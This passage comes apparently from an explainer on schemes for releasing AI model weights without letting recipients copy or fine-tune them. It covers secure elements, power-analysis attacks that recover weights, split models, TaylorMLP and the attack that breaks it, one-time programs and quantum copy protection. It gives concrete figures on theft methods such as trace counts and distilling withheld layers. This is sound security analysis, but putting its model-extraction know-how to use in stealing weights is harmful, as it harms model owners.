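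Mercadier and colleagues tested the scheme on a network for handwritten digits with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons, or about 150,000 weights. They estimated that each image would take 36.7 seconds with a 120 MHz microcontroller as the secure element. Chips that handled more instructions per request were no faster, because every neuron's output depends on values from the whole previous layer. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 7 billion weights would take about 20 days per token.

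These figures are for a mode that hides the network's weights but not its structure. Hiding both is possible but adds overhead. For the AES cipher, hiding the structure as well increased the number of requests to the smallest chip from 290 to about 12,000.

The slowness also makes it harder to copy the model by querying it. Shen and colleagues needed about 8.4 million queries to copy a smaller digit network, which would take almost ten years on one such chip. A faster chip would be more convenient for honest users, but it would also remove this obstacle to copying.

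### Reading secrets from power consumption

A chip that blocks access to its memory can still leak secrets through its power consumption. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much this threatens neural networks.

Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), in *Guess My Weight*, recovered all 32 bits of one weight from a microcontroller. They ran the chip with 500 sets of known random weights and recorded 50,000 power traces, which are measurements of power use during a run. They used these traces to learn how power use varies with the number of 1s in the binary form of a product. They then supplied known inputs to a network with a fixed secret weight and looked for the value that best explained the new traces. The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 171 traces, and always with 263 or more.

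This was close to the easiest case. The network had only 19 neurons, including its inputs, and the target was the first weight in the first layer, which multiplies a number the attacker chooses. Fillo and colleagues also learned the power patterns from the same board they later attacked, whereas a thief would normally have to learn them from a different board.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks on whole trained networks by an attacker who knows the architecture and gets noise-free measurements. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover an AES key, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly.

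One reason is rounding. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding either 0.31 or 0.32 to a running total of 512 gives 512, so the attacker can't tell which product the machine added. Deeper layers also receive less varied inputs, which give the attacker fewer ways to tell weights apart.

But a thief doesn't need the exact weights. With 5,000 perfect traces, the simulated copy of the eight-layer network was as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network needed 20,000 traces, and 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer one. Recovering only the early layers still reduced the data needed to train a replacement.

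Realistic noise made the attack far less effective. Qaiss and colleagues used over 12 million traces of a larger image network and recovered 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74 per cent of the second layer's. Their results suggest that stealing a large language model by measuring power is well beyond current methods.

The same reassurance doesn't apply to a secure element like the one in *OBSCURE*, because a thief could use power analysis to recover its encryption keys instead of the weights. Ciphers are easier to attack this way, and the chip's keys would unlock everything. Mercadier and colleagues argue that such a simple chip is easier to protect against these measurements than a TEE, but they did not design or test the hardware.

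### Keeping some layers on a server

An owner can avoid special hardware by giving the recipient most of the layers and running the rest on a server. The owner can then count requests, charge for them and refuse further service.

The choice of which layers to withhold matters. Suppose the owner withholds only a language model's final layer, which takes 4,096 numbers and returns a score for each token. The recipient runs the earlier layers, so they can send the server any 4,096 numbers. The layer is linear, so 4,097 requests are enough to recover it, just as four were enough for the linear model with three inputs.

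Withholding a block of middle layers makes this harder, because the block is not linear. The recipient can still record the block's inputs and outputs and train a replacement on them, which is distillation of only the small part of the model they lack. As with the locked networks, replacing the missing part is likely to cost much less than training the whole model did.

A split model needs a round trip to the server for every token, because each token depends on the one before. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a single conversation can't exceed 20 tokens a second, however fast the recipient's machine is. The recipient also has to send the server intermediate values computed from their own data. Carpov and colleagues reconstructed the style of people's handwriting from ten such values, so a hospital that can't send out patient records may not be able to use a split model either.

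### Weights that run but resist fine-tuning

*Taylor Unswift* (2024) proposes TaylorMLP, a format that needs no server or special chip. It is meant to let people run a language model only at reduced speed and to keep them from recovering its weights. It replaces the weights with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function near a chosen point.

A single artificial neuron illustrates the idea. Suppose it computes 2·e^(3x), where 2 and 3 are its secret weights. Near x = 0, this is approximately

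2 + 6x + 9x².

At x = 0.1, the neuron gives 2.70 and the approximation gives 2.69. At x = 1, the neuron gives about 40 and the approximation about 17. The owner therefore needs more terms to cover a wider range of inputs, and extra terms take longer to compute. In TaylorMLP, this slowdown of up to about eight times is meant to discourage large-scale misuse.

In this example, a user can recover the weights from the coefficients. The first coefficient is 2, and dividing the second by the first gives 3. The real format mixes many neurons, and *Taylor Unswift* showed in tests that users could not reconstruct the weights by training on data from ordinary tasks.

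*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack on the format that recovers the original weights from a single released copy. Recipients who use it can then run the model at full speed and fine-tune it like any other.

Yang and colleagues also propose formal definitions for future schemes. In the weakest, the attacker gets the released weights and wins by producing weights close enough to the originals. Another definition covers attackers who try to compute the model's answers with less computation than the released program uses. It limits them to less computing power than one run of that program takes, because otherwise they could always win by distillation, but a real thief would be willing to use the equivalent of a million runs once to get a faster copy.

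Under their strongest definition, the attacker receives two sets of weights trained on the same data and has to identify which one the owner released. If the two models ever give noticeably different answers, the attacker can find out by running them and comparing. A correct scheme can therefore meet this definition only if the attacker lacks the resources for even that comparison. iO avoids the problem because its definition compares only programs with identical behaviour.

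None of the three definitions covers fine-tuning directly. A recipient might leave the disguised weights unchanged and train a few added layers around them, so a format could hide its weights perfectly and still not prevent modification.

### Programs that run once or can't be copied

A one-time program works on a single input and is then useless. The owner encrypts a circuit so that each wire carries one of two random keys, which stand for 0 and 1. Someone with one key for each input wire can compute the output and nothing else. The owner stores each pair of input keys in a memory device that releases the key the recipient asks for and destroys the other.

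A black-and-white image of 784 pixels would need 784 of these devices, or one chip that does the same job, and each additional image would need new keys and a new encrypted circuit. Common versions of the circuit use about 32 bytes for each AND gate and none for XOR gates. By the earlier arithmetic, a model with 7 billion weights would need roughly 34 terabytes for one token.

Quantum copy protection would store the program in a quantum state. Because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state exactly, the scheme is meant to let a recipient run the program repeatedly but not turn it into two working programs. Like obfuscation, it can't protect a function that the recipient can learn by querying it. Cryptographers have constructions for certain functions, such as pseudorandom functions, but these rely on strong assumptions that include iO. Protecting a large model would also require a quantum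 computer that can run it and preserve the state without errors.

### What the recipient can still do

The table assumes that each method's hardware or cryptography works as intended.

| Method | Prevents copying | Prevents fine-tuning | Limits queries | Owner can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in a TEE | Yes | Yes | If the protected software counts them | Yes, when the machine next needs the key |
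| Program with a secure element | Yes, without the chip | Yes | Only by being slow | Only by recovering the chip |
| Some layers on a server | Only for the withheld layers | No | Yes, until the recipient replaces the layers | Yes, until the recipient replaces the layers |
| TaylorMLP | No | No | No | No |
| One-time programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but each run is used up |
| Quantum copy protection | Yes | Not necessarily | No | Only if the recipient returns the state |

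Withdrawing access to a model in a TEE takes some planning. NVIDIA leaves the decryption keys under the owner's control, but the machine is typically verified only at startup, so refusing the key later doesn't stop a model that is already running. The owner could require regular renewals, but not at an air-gapped site, which has no outside connection. Google offers Gemini for such sites, where an owner would need to build in an expiry date and a clock that the recipient can't turn back.

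Query limits in a TEE have a similar weakness. The protected software can count requests, but a restart may reset the count unless the chip or the key-release service stores it. In NVIDIA's design, the customer also decides which usage records anyone may keep, so the owner may never see the patterns that would reveal distillation. Distillation remains possible under any method that allows enough queries.
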